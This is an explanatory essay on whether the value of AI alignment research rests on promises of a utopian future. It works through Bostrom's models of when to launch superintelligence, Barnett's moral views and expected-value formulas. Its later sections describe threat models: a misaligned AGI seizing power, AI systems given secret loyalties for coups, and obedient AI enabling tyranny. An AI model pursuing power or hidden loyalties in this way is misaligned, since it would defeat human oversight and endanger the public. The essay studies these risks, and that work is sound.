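# Does the value of AI alignment research depend on the promise of a utopian future?

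## How did alignment research come to be justified by the promise of a utopian future?

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers security and misuse (harm that people do through an AI system that obeys them). Most of the dispute about the value of alignment research concerns two kinds of AI that companies are trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

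Many defenders of alignment research present it as the step that lets humanity gain enormous benefits from AI systems, such as cures for most diseases, material abundance and much longer lives. A future that much better than the present can fairly be called utopian, though the people who promise it tend to avoid the word. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), for example, OpenAI says it does not expect "an unqualified utopia".

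Authors define the key terms differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies.

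The word "alignment" is used even more loosely. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the technical problem with a chess analogy. A novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people may be in the novice's position when a system more competent than they are pursues goals that conflict with theirs. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defines solving alignment more broadly, as a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. Such a feed does largely what its owner intends, so it is aligned under the narrower definition. Altman's definition therefore includes much of the good future that alignment is supposed to bring about.

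### How RLHF works

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Language models that have had only their first round of training continue text instead of answering questions, and RLHF addresses this basic flaw. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an untuned model from Meta was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name and then rambled on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. A model with RLHF and related training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

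*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method. Researchers at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, then trained GPT-3, the company's large language model, to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT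 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to stay within a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

RLHF made the product better, and Lambert credits it with enabling the success of ChatGPT, so the same work counts as both alignment research and product development. Its target is also modest. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. Developers now combine RLHF with other training stages, including newer training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

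### Three reasons for the research

Defenders of alignment research give three reasons for doing it, which are easy to distinguish in principle, though defenders often mix them in their writing.

The practical reason is that people use AI systems now and need them to behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues start from this concern, since models that invent facts, produce toxic text or ignore instructions are a problem for anyone who builds on them. The preventive reason is that a highly capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The utopian reason is that aligned AI would make the future wonderful, so alignment research is valuable for the benefits it makes possible.

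All three appear in Anthropic's 2023 statement, sorted by how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, the research mostly speeds the arrival of beneficial uses and reduces the harms of current systems. If it is hard but feasible, the research may avert a catastrophe. If nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, the research should provide evidence of that, so that the world's institutions can stop anyone from building one. A utopia figures only in the first two cases, because in the third the research is most useful when it persuades people to give up on the technology.

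The preventive and utopian reasons overlap, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would also deprive humanity of whatever good future lay ahead. They differ on whether the catastrophe would be so bad because of the deaths of the people alive at the time or because of the loss of everything that would have come afterwards.

### From cosmic futures to company mission statements

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and stark version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which tried to count what humanity loses by developing technology slowly. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the region loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss rises to about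 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although he admits that his argument seems to favor hurry. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. So for anyone who wants to maximize the total of worthwhile lives, whether the great future happens matters far more than when. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since one percent of a future that could last a billion years is ten million years.

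Bostrom's paper is about technology in general and mentions AI only briefly. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the same values to AI. Much of it is about how people might control a machine far more intelligent than they are. In the last sentence, Bostrom describes humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", as reducing existential risk and finding a path towards "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". By then the utopian argument for alignment research was more or less complete. It held that controlling such a machine would let humanity avoid disaster and go on to use the resources of the cosmos.

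The companies used plainer language at first. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Its founders wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom and the possible damage equally hard to imagine. Their announcement mentions neither Bostrom nor alignment. Its closest reference to alignment is the word "safely", in the founders' wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording appears in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the text for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk. The copy on OpenAI's own site in June 2026 lacks that word (OpenAI, 2015).

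OpenAI was more definite in its 2018 Charter, which gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and committed it to the research needed to make AGI safe. Benefit was the aim, and safety research was a condition of reaching it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, also presented research as a step towards benefit when it introduced itself in 2021. It wanted research advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then to deploy them in a way that benefits people (Anthropic, 2021). That text announced a $124 million funding round, so one would expect it to emphasise the upside. Two years later Anthropic sounded more worried. It said it had started the company because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and "we aren't confident it will go well".

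In the same year, OpenAI argued that because the upside of AGI is so great, stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable, so society and the developers have to work out how to get it right. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a great upside is a reason not to stop, but it affects whether stopping is possible only indirectly, by tempting more people to build AGI.

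### Amodei's statement of the link

Amodei gave the plainest version of the utopian justification in October 2024. Some people took him for a pessimist because Anthropic spends so much effort on risks. He disagreed, writing that a main reason for that effort is that risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He then described what that future might hold in five areas, from biology and physical health to work and meaning.

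The claim rests on a premise about where effort matters. Amodei thinks market forces will deliver the basic technology and many of its benefits more or less whatever anyone does, unless the risks derail everything, but that the risks depend heavily on what people choose to do. If he is right, a person who wants the good future should work on the risks, because extra effort there changes the outcome. But if the benefits also need political choices or institutions that nobody is building, reducing the risks will not be enough to secure them, and alignment research contributes a good deal less to that future.

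In the same essay, Amodei worries that AI companies praising the benefits of AI can come off like propagandists, and he considers it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time talking up what one sells. He is also put off by public figures who speak of the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people and that they need something to fight for. So the best-known recent statement of the utopian argument includes his warning about why people in his position should seldom make it. That warning is a good reason to check the argument's premises rather than take them on trust, though it doesn't refute the argument.

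Altman was less hesitant. In his essay on the "gentle singularity", which Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025, he suggests first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. This makes alignment the first step towards the utopian future. In July 2026, Fortune quoted him as still expecting superintelligence to be "hugely positive".

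By then, OpenAI's official principles still promised as much as ever, but they had come to treat alignment as one of several conditions for fulfilling that promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) opens with a vision of widespread flourishing and immediately adds that it is not guaranteed. The first obstacle he names is a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Technical alignment comes up later, as one part of a safety strategy that also relies on society adapting to each new level of capability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the document as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power.

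Amodei, too, wrote more about danger in 2026 without dropping the promise. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes his earlier essay as an attempt to give people something inspiring to fight for, then turns to the risks. He objects to people who think about AI *risk* in a quasi-religious way, much as he had earlier objected to the prophets of its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he calls on the industry to slow down so that safety work can catch up. Even that essay opens with the benefits: growth, abundance, democracy, and progress against disease. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

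Amodei's story about his father reflects a change in who the promised utopia is for. In 2003, Bostrom was concerned mostly with vast numbers of people who do not exist yet, and for their sake a delay of millions of years would be well worth it if it made the outcome safer. Amodei's utopia is largely for people now alive, who could die during a delay of even ten years. Bostrom had already acknowledged in 2003 that speed matters as well as safety on a person-affecting view, which counts only how an act affects people who exist or will exist anyway, because people now living have to survive long enough to enjoy the results. He argued from that view in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence. So two people can both justify alignment research by the promise of a utopian future and still disagree widely about how long it is worth waiting for.

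### Two questions that run together

Justifying alignment research by the promise of a utopian future tends to merge the question of whether the research is worth doing with the separate question of whether AGI is worth building. The research is then valued as a means to AGI's benefits, so anyone who doubts that AGI is worth having will doubt the research too.

The other reasons don't tie the questions together. The preventive reason requires only that somebody may build AGI, whether or not they should. Someone who opposes building it can still want researchers to work on making it safe, just as an opponent of nuclear power can want safer reactors. The practical reason doesn't depend on AGI at all, since systems already in use misbehave. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario separates the questions most clearly, because there alignment research is worth doing to show that AGI should not be built.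 Someone can also want AGI but see little use for alignment research, if they think the danger is slight or that ordinary engineering will take care of it.

People often sort each other into two camps in this debate. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also worry about AI but thought the letter neglected harms already under way. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) label the two stereotypes "Alignment" and "Ethics" and argue that real opinions cut across them. There are at least seven positions on the value of alignment research.

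Company leaders such as Altman and Amodei think that AGI is worth building and that alignment research helps people get its benefits safely. Accelerationists want the same benefits and think that caution mostly delays them. Researchers who focus on existential risk want alignment solved to avert a disaster, whatever sort of future follows. Others accept that alignment may succeed but think this would not be enough, because an obedient AI serves the aims of whoever commands it. Critics in AI ethics argue that talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, distracts from present harms and flatters the companies that cause them. Opponents of AGI think that nobody should build it, some because they doubt that anyone could control it and some because they would not want it even under control. Many of them favour tool AI, built for bounded tasks under human direction. Many working engineers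 take no view on these questions and just want the model to do what the user asked.

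## How does the argument from a utopian future work, and how much depends on it?

The argument from a utopian future has five steps.

1. Somebody will probably build AGI.
2. If it is aligned, there is some chance that a utopian future follows.
3. If it is misaligned, humanity loses that future and may suffer a catastrophe as well.
4. Alignment research makes it more likely that AGI will be aligned.
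5. So alignment research is valuable, and its value grows with the value of the utopia.

Each of the five steps has some plausibility, and a person can accept them all while thinking utopia unlikely. But the third step combines the loss of a utopia, which matters only if one was available, with a catastrophe, which is bad either way. Simple algebra separates these two losses.

### The argument as a formula

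Count a future without AGI as worth zero and measure every other future against it. Let q be the chance that somebody builds AGI, a the chance that it is aligned if somebody does, and g the chance of utopia if it is aligned. Let U be the value of utopia, M the value of an aligned but ordinary future, and C the value of a misaligned one, which is negative if it is worse than having no AGI. The expected value of the future is then

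q × [a × (gU + (1 − g)M) + (1 − a) × C]

Alignment research raises a. Each small increase in a moves some probability from the misaligned future to the aligned ones, so its value per unit is

q × [gU + (1 − g)M − C]

In the formula, gU stands for the utopian reason for alignment research, −C for the preventive reason, and the middle term for the ordinary benefits of an AGI that works. The formula leaves out the practical reason because that reason doesn't depend on AGI. It also assumes that the research changes only a, although the research may change q if it helps companies build AGI sooner.

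Nobody knows these quantities, but suppose q is 0.8, g is 0.1, U is 100, M is 5 and C is −100, which makes a misaligned future as bad as utopia is good. The bracket is then 10 + 4.5 + 100 = 114.5, and utopia contributes only 10 of that. If utopia were impossible and every aligned future were ordinary, the bracket would still be 105. On these numbers, rejecting the utopian promise entirely lowers the value of alignment research by about 8%. Multiplying 114.5 by q gives 91.6, so one extra percentage point of alignment is worth about 0.92.

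The result depends heavily on C. If misaligned AGI would be useless but harmless, and so worth zero, the bracket shrinks to 14.5 and utopia supplies more than two thirds of it. People who don't think misaligned AI is very dangerous therefore rely most on utopia to justify alignment research.

On the same numbers, alignment research can be worth a lot even when AGI isn't worth building. With C back at −100, aligned AGI is worth 14.5 on average and misaligned AGI is worth −100, so building AGI is better than not building it only if the chance of alignment is above about 87%. Someone who puts the chance at 60% should oppose building AGI but should still want the research if others are likely to build it anyway.

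### Astronomical stakes

We can now set U at a million and keep everything else the same. That number is fairly modest by the standards of people who think about the far future. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Nick Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point at no less than a hundred times a million human lives.

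The bracket is now 100,104.5, and utopia supplies 99.9% of it. The catastrophe, which made up most of the case before, now contributes almost nothing. Building AGI also beats not building it whenever the chance of alignment is above roughly 0.1%, so a person who took these numbers literally would go ahead even with about a 99.9% chance of disaster.

If not building AGI has a value of zero, the highest risk of misalignment worth accepting always equals the share of the bracket that comes from good outcomes rather than averted catastrophe. That share is about 13% in the modest example and 99.9% in the astronomical one. So anyone who makes the promised future the main reason for alignment research also gives a reason to build AGI even when the risk of misalignment is very high.

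A good response for a believer in astronomical stakes is to deny that a future without AGI is worth zero. People who declined to build AGI now might reach the same utopia later, by another route or by building AGI more carefully. Suppose the chance of that is 5%. Not building AGI now is then worth 50,000, and the chance of alignment must be at least slightly over 50% for building it to be the better choice. The value of the research doesn't change, because it depends on the difference in value between aligned and misaligned AGI. This is close to Bostrom's position in 2003, which put safety far ahead of speed.

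Another response is to give such distant outcomes no weight in the decision. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* does this, arguing that people can reliably predict only the short-term consequences of a policy. U then includes only what AGI could do for people alive now, which could still be a great deal.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison that critics of AI companies often make.

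His simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, allows only two choices: launch superintelligence immediately or never. If it never arrives, the average person has about 40 years left. (Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.) If it arrives and goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

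(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is also twice as good. It falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

In the earlier formula, success gains the average person 1,360 extra years of life and failure loses 40. Each percentage point of risk that alignment research removes adds 14 years to life expectancy, 13.6 of which nobody would have had without superintelligence. So 97% of the research's value comes from the promised future, and the break-even risk is also 97%. In the version with only 20 extra years, the promised future accounts for a third of the value. A utopia for people now alive can account for most of the value of alignment research, just as a cosmic one can, if it includes extremely long lives.

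In reality people can also wait, and researchers can use the time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year while about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which it declines. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best.

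Rearranging it shows that people should wait only until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the deaths during that year would roughly cancel out the benefit. When research halves the risk each year, people should wait until it is about 3%.

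These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
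| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The top row is counterintuitive. With no progress on safety, the best choice in this model is to launch without waiting, even at a risk of 95%, because people die during the delay and the risk doesn't fall. (At 99%, the best choice is never to launch.) Alignment research makes waiting worthwhile by reducing the risk.

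Bostrom then adds complications, which change the best launch time much less if alignment research makes steady progress than if it barely advances. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, and adding a typical reluctance to gamble with one's life makes the best wait 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best waits in the same four versions are 9.4, 11.3, 6.7 and 8.4 years.

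In the more elaborate models, safety no longer improves at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall": weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. A pause at that point improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier, and the best length is often months or a few years. In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner. His summary of the advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be prepared to slow down once they have it.

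Bostrom also models safety tests. In his model, a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails any given test 30% of the time, and researchers retest it each time they cut its risk by a fifth. People can then launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing a date in advance. He notes that the tests are worth much less if the people in charge won't let the results change their decision.

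Giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need AGI would favor a later launch, because most people could then expect to survive a long delay. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if such a breakthrough were clearly on its way.

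### Objections to Bostrom's models

Häggström finds the paper reckless. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom make a case for hurrying and, when challenged, answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but he also writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He names the moral stance behind this conclusion in the preceding sentence, but someone could easily quote the conclusion without it.

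Häggström also doubts that the models capture what existing people want. He guesses that most of them would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Many people care about their grandchildren, later generations and humanity's survival, but the models mostly count years of life. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young also love people who are old, but this doesn't address concern for people who aren't born yet.

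Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks anyone planning to launch superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection would hold even if Bostrom's calculations were correct, just as a surgeon who correctly judges that an operation would help still has to ask the patient. Replying to a similar point from a reader, Bostrom said that one can work out the tradeoffs to inform a choice without settling who should make it.

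Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, raised further problems. One concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of doom to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then scores a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors.

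Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. He did not mean it to show that a risk that high is acceptable. He built other models because this one leaves out how the benefits and deaths are distributed and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, even when the expected outcomes match. The reader accepted the clarification but thought the objection also applied to the later models, with smaller percentages.

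I's hard to disagree with Bostrom about what the 97% means, since it is a break-even point for one quantity.

The more serious complaint is that the choice of moral view determined the answer. If only existing people matter and only AI can give them very long lives, large gambles are almost automatically justified. By similar reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

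Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it could be part of a sensible mixed view. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served their existing citizens than everyone who might ever live. His critics agreed that governments discount future people, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

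The critics have the stronger argument here, because a modest concern for the future changes the results a lot. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and average life expectancy is 774 years. Now suppose people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, which is a small sacrifice for people expecting to live for centuries. They could then wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to about 16%.

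### Barnett's three moral views

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) questions the assumption made so far that a misaligned future would be bad. He concludes that the value of alignment work depends on which of three moral views one holds.

A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, or of satisfied preferences, no matter who has them. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave nothing of value behind, but misaligned AIs that replaced humanity would probably build a civilization of their own. If they were conscious, their wellbeing or satisfied preferences would count as much as anyone's. C would then be large and positive. It might be as large as the value of an aligned future, in which case the bracket in the formula would be close to zero however large U was.

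Barnett gives several reasons to take this possibility seriously. Octopuses and humans descend from a very primitive common ancestor, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once and may not be rare. AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable. And most humans aren't utilitarians. They want to preserve wild places, for instance, even where a utilitarian might prefer data centers full of happy minds. Barnett concludes that, on this view, the value of alignment work is unclear and plausibly neutral.

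Alignment work is clearly valuable to someone who wants the human species to survive for its own sake, and so is delaying AI. Such a person might postpone a cure for ageing by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die in the meantime. Barnett rejects this view because it puts a biological category ahead of the individuals in it.

The remaining view gives priority to people who are alive now or will be soon. Alignment work is clearly valuable on this view too, because people don't want to die and AIs that shared their preferences would protect them. But delaying AI could deprive people of longer and richer lives. Barnett draws on the economist Chad Jones, who found that on some assumptions the gains from AI could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. On more cautious assumptions about the value of extra wealth, the gains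 in Jones's models justify far less risk, unless AI also lengthens lives. Barnett guesses that delay does existing people more harm than good if the risk is below one in three.

Alignment work therefore looks valuable on two of the three views, neither of which depends on a cosmic utopia. Its value is in doubt on total utilitarianism, the view that made Bostrom's astronomical numbers so important.

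The strongest reply to Barnett's post came from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, in the discussion under it. He argued that nearly all the value a utilitarian cares about would come from people or AIs deliberately trying to create it, and very little from the by-products of an economy. Computers used to support good lives could create far more value than the same computers running AI workers. So it matters who would set out to create good lives. Greenblatt expects that thoughtful humans, given time to reflect, would come closer to doing so than AIs with the odd, tangled goals that failed training might produce.

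Another participant made a similar point with a toy model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, since some people are utilitarians. A misaligned AI's values are one set drawn at random from the million. If every set present in a future gets equal weight, utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the influence in the aligned future and, on average, a millionth in the misaligned one. Barnett answered that human values also drift between generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The participant agreed but still expected future humans to share far more with present ones than a misaligned AI would.

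The toy model assumes part of what it is meant to prove, since an AI trained on human writing wouldn't draw its values at random. Still, Greenblatt's side seems to have the stronger case, because we know that some humans want to create good lives for others but know almost nothing about what a misaligned superintelligence would want. This supports alignment research only if people with such aims get to act on them after alignment succeeds. So for a total utilitarian, a great deal depends on g.

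### The chance of utopia and the chance of doom

Some people who care about the long-term future conclude that raising the chance of utopia matters more than lowering the chance of doom. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* is part of a series of essays arguing for this. On this view, humanity is already fairly likely to survive but may be very far from the best future it could have, so there is more room to improve how well things go after survival than to improve the chance of surviving.

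An example from the same series assumes an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future worth 10% of the best possible one if it does. Eliminating all risk to survival would add 2% of the best possible value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). The second gain is 36 times the first, but this comparison doesn't account for which problem is easier to make progress on.

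The earlier formula shows when this claim holds. A small increase in g is worth q × a × (U − M) per unit. Suppose a is 0.5, another invented number. If U is 100, this is 38, against 91.6 for alignment, so preventing misalignment matters more. If U is a million, it is about 400,000, against about 80,000 for alignment, so improving the odds of utopia matters five times as much. In general, once U is far larger than the other values, raising g by a percentage point is worth more than raising a by the same amount whenever g is smaller than a. Forethought accepts the converse, that if a near-best future is very likely once humanity survives, there is more to gain from ensuring survival.

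Some total utilitarians would rate even a future with ten billion happy people around every star as mediocre, because machines built solely to produce good experiences might create 10¹⁵ times as much value. On that view, giving AI utilitarian goals could matter more than making it follow human wishes. Critics answer that if every group tried to load its own values into AI instead of cooperating to avoid disaster, they might all end up with nothing. Others say that a universe converted into simulated brains sounds like a nightmare. A very large U can therefore depend on a utopia that hardly anybody wants.

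Even a more appealing utopia leaves a difficulty for the utopian defense of alignment research. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend raises a, but it need not raise g. The larger the promised future, the stronger the case for working instead on what people will do with aligned AI.

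## If alignment were solved, would a good future follow?

Suppose alignment research succeeds completely, and every advanced AI system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Then a, in the notation of the previous section, is 1, and the utopian argument depends on g, the chance that aligned AGI leads to utopia. There are at least five arguments that g could still be low.

All of them deny that alignment is sufficient for a good future, meaning that it would guarantee one. Alignment could still be necessary, just as a petrol car needs fuel to reach the coast but also needs a driver who wants to go there. Few defenders of alignment research would call alignment sufficient if asked directly, so showing that it isn't does little to weaken their case. The arguments matter more if they show that the other conditions for a good future are unlikely to hold, or that alignment makes one of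 them harder to meet.

### Obedient AI serves whoever commands it

The most familiar argument is about who gives an AGI its orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers an AGI capable enough to dominate humanity and argues roughly as follows.

1. Whoever controls such an AGI has far more power than any existing technology gives anyone.
2. If the AGI is aligned, it works towards its controllers' goals, including bad ones.
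3. Some people who want to dominate others will probably get control of one.
4. So aligned AGI brings a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

They consider this alongside the standard worry about misalignment. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with the wrong goals would have a reason to take control from people. They call the result the AGI alignment dilemma, in which an AGI may seize power for itself if it is misaligned or for somebody else if it is aligned. Misuse on this scale also seems to require alignment, since a would-be dictator would need an AGI that followed instructions.

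The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of alignment, because an AGI is always aligned with some group and may harm the interests of everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that alignment doesn't logically imply misuse, because the group could include every being whose interests matter morally.

In practice this offers little reassurance, because no existing alignment method works only for the all-inclusive group. RLHF trains a model to do whatever its raters reward. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by altering the patterns of activity inside it, can make the model more or less honest. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which a language model supplies the feedback, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

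How easily someone can misuse these methods depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it messages can try to get it to break its rules. Retraining it requires permission to fine-tune it, and altering its internal activity requires access to the model itself. The developer has all three kinds of access, as does anyone who steals the model or downloads an openly released one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, and they point out that a government or a company's owners could force the designers to misuse the model.

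Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways people could seize power using AI that does exactly what they intend. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop a coup. AI that does those jobs removes this check. A head of government could replace staff and troops with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems that no security test detects. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks.

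The best reply is that designers can intend their AI to refuse such orders. An AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would probably be very good at it, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept, and giving it that goal would take alignment research. But designers also face pressure in the other direction. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it, but people who can do that can also replace its goals with worse ones.

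A similar tension affects how lasting the alignment should be. An AGI might share its controllers' goals only as they are today, or it might keep following those goals as they change. The more lasting kind protects better against an AI takeover, but it also helps someone with a long, complicated plan to take over a country. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope that partial alignment could prevent an AI takeover without enabling a human one, though they admit it could also produce the worst of both.

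They don't conclude that people should give up on alignment. They favor methods that keep a model's behavior stable under attack, and especially good governance. Slowing a race between companies or countries, for example, should reduce the risks of both AI takeover and misuse, while a technical method may reduce one and increase the other.

The formula from the previous section can be used to work out how likely misuse would have to be to cancel the value of alignment. With utopia worth 100, an ordinary aligned future 5, misaligned AGI −100 and a 10% chance of utopia after alignment, the bracket came to 114.5. Suppose a share d of aligned futures end in tyranny instead of being ordinary. If tyranny is as bad as misaligned AGI, the bracket becomes 114.5 − 105d. Even if a fifth of aligned futures are tyrannies, it is 93.5, and alignment is still well worth having. If tyranny is three times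 as bad, perhaps because billions of people would live under it for a very long time, the bracket becomes 114.5 − 305d, which falls to zero when d is about 38%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that someone who thinks alignment research is harmful on these grounds has to believe that tyranny is both a likely result of alignment and much worse than losing control to AI.

The two dangers are also linked. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with power and couldn't easily use other people to monitor them. If the systems were secretly misaligned, the attempt would give them a chance to take power themselves.

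### The danger may lie in the power itself

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even if nobody used AGI to become a dictator. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he sees the basic danger as how much destructive power superintelligence would make available, and whether people or the machine control it as secondary.

Nielsen starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be some technology that would inevitably end humanity once people discovered it. Nielsen uses a more extreme version. A "recipe for ruin" is a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity, or kill more than 90% of people. The argument then has these steps:

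1. There may be recipes for ruin that nobody has found yet.
2. Superintelligence would speed up their discovery and reduce the skill and money needed to use them.
3. Aligning individual AI systems won't keep this knowledge from spreading.
4. So a world with aligned superintelligence could still end in catastrophe.

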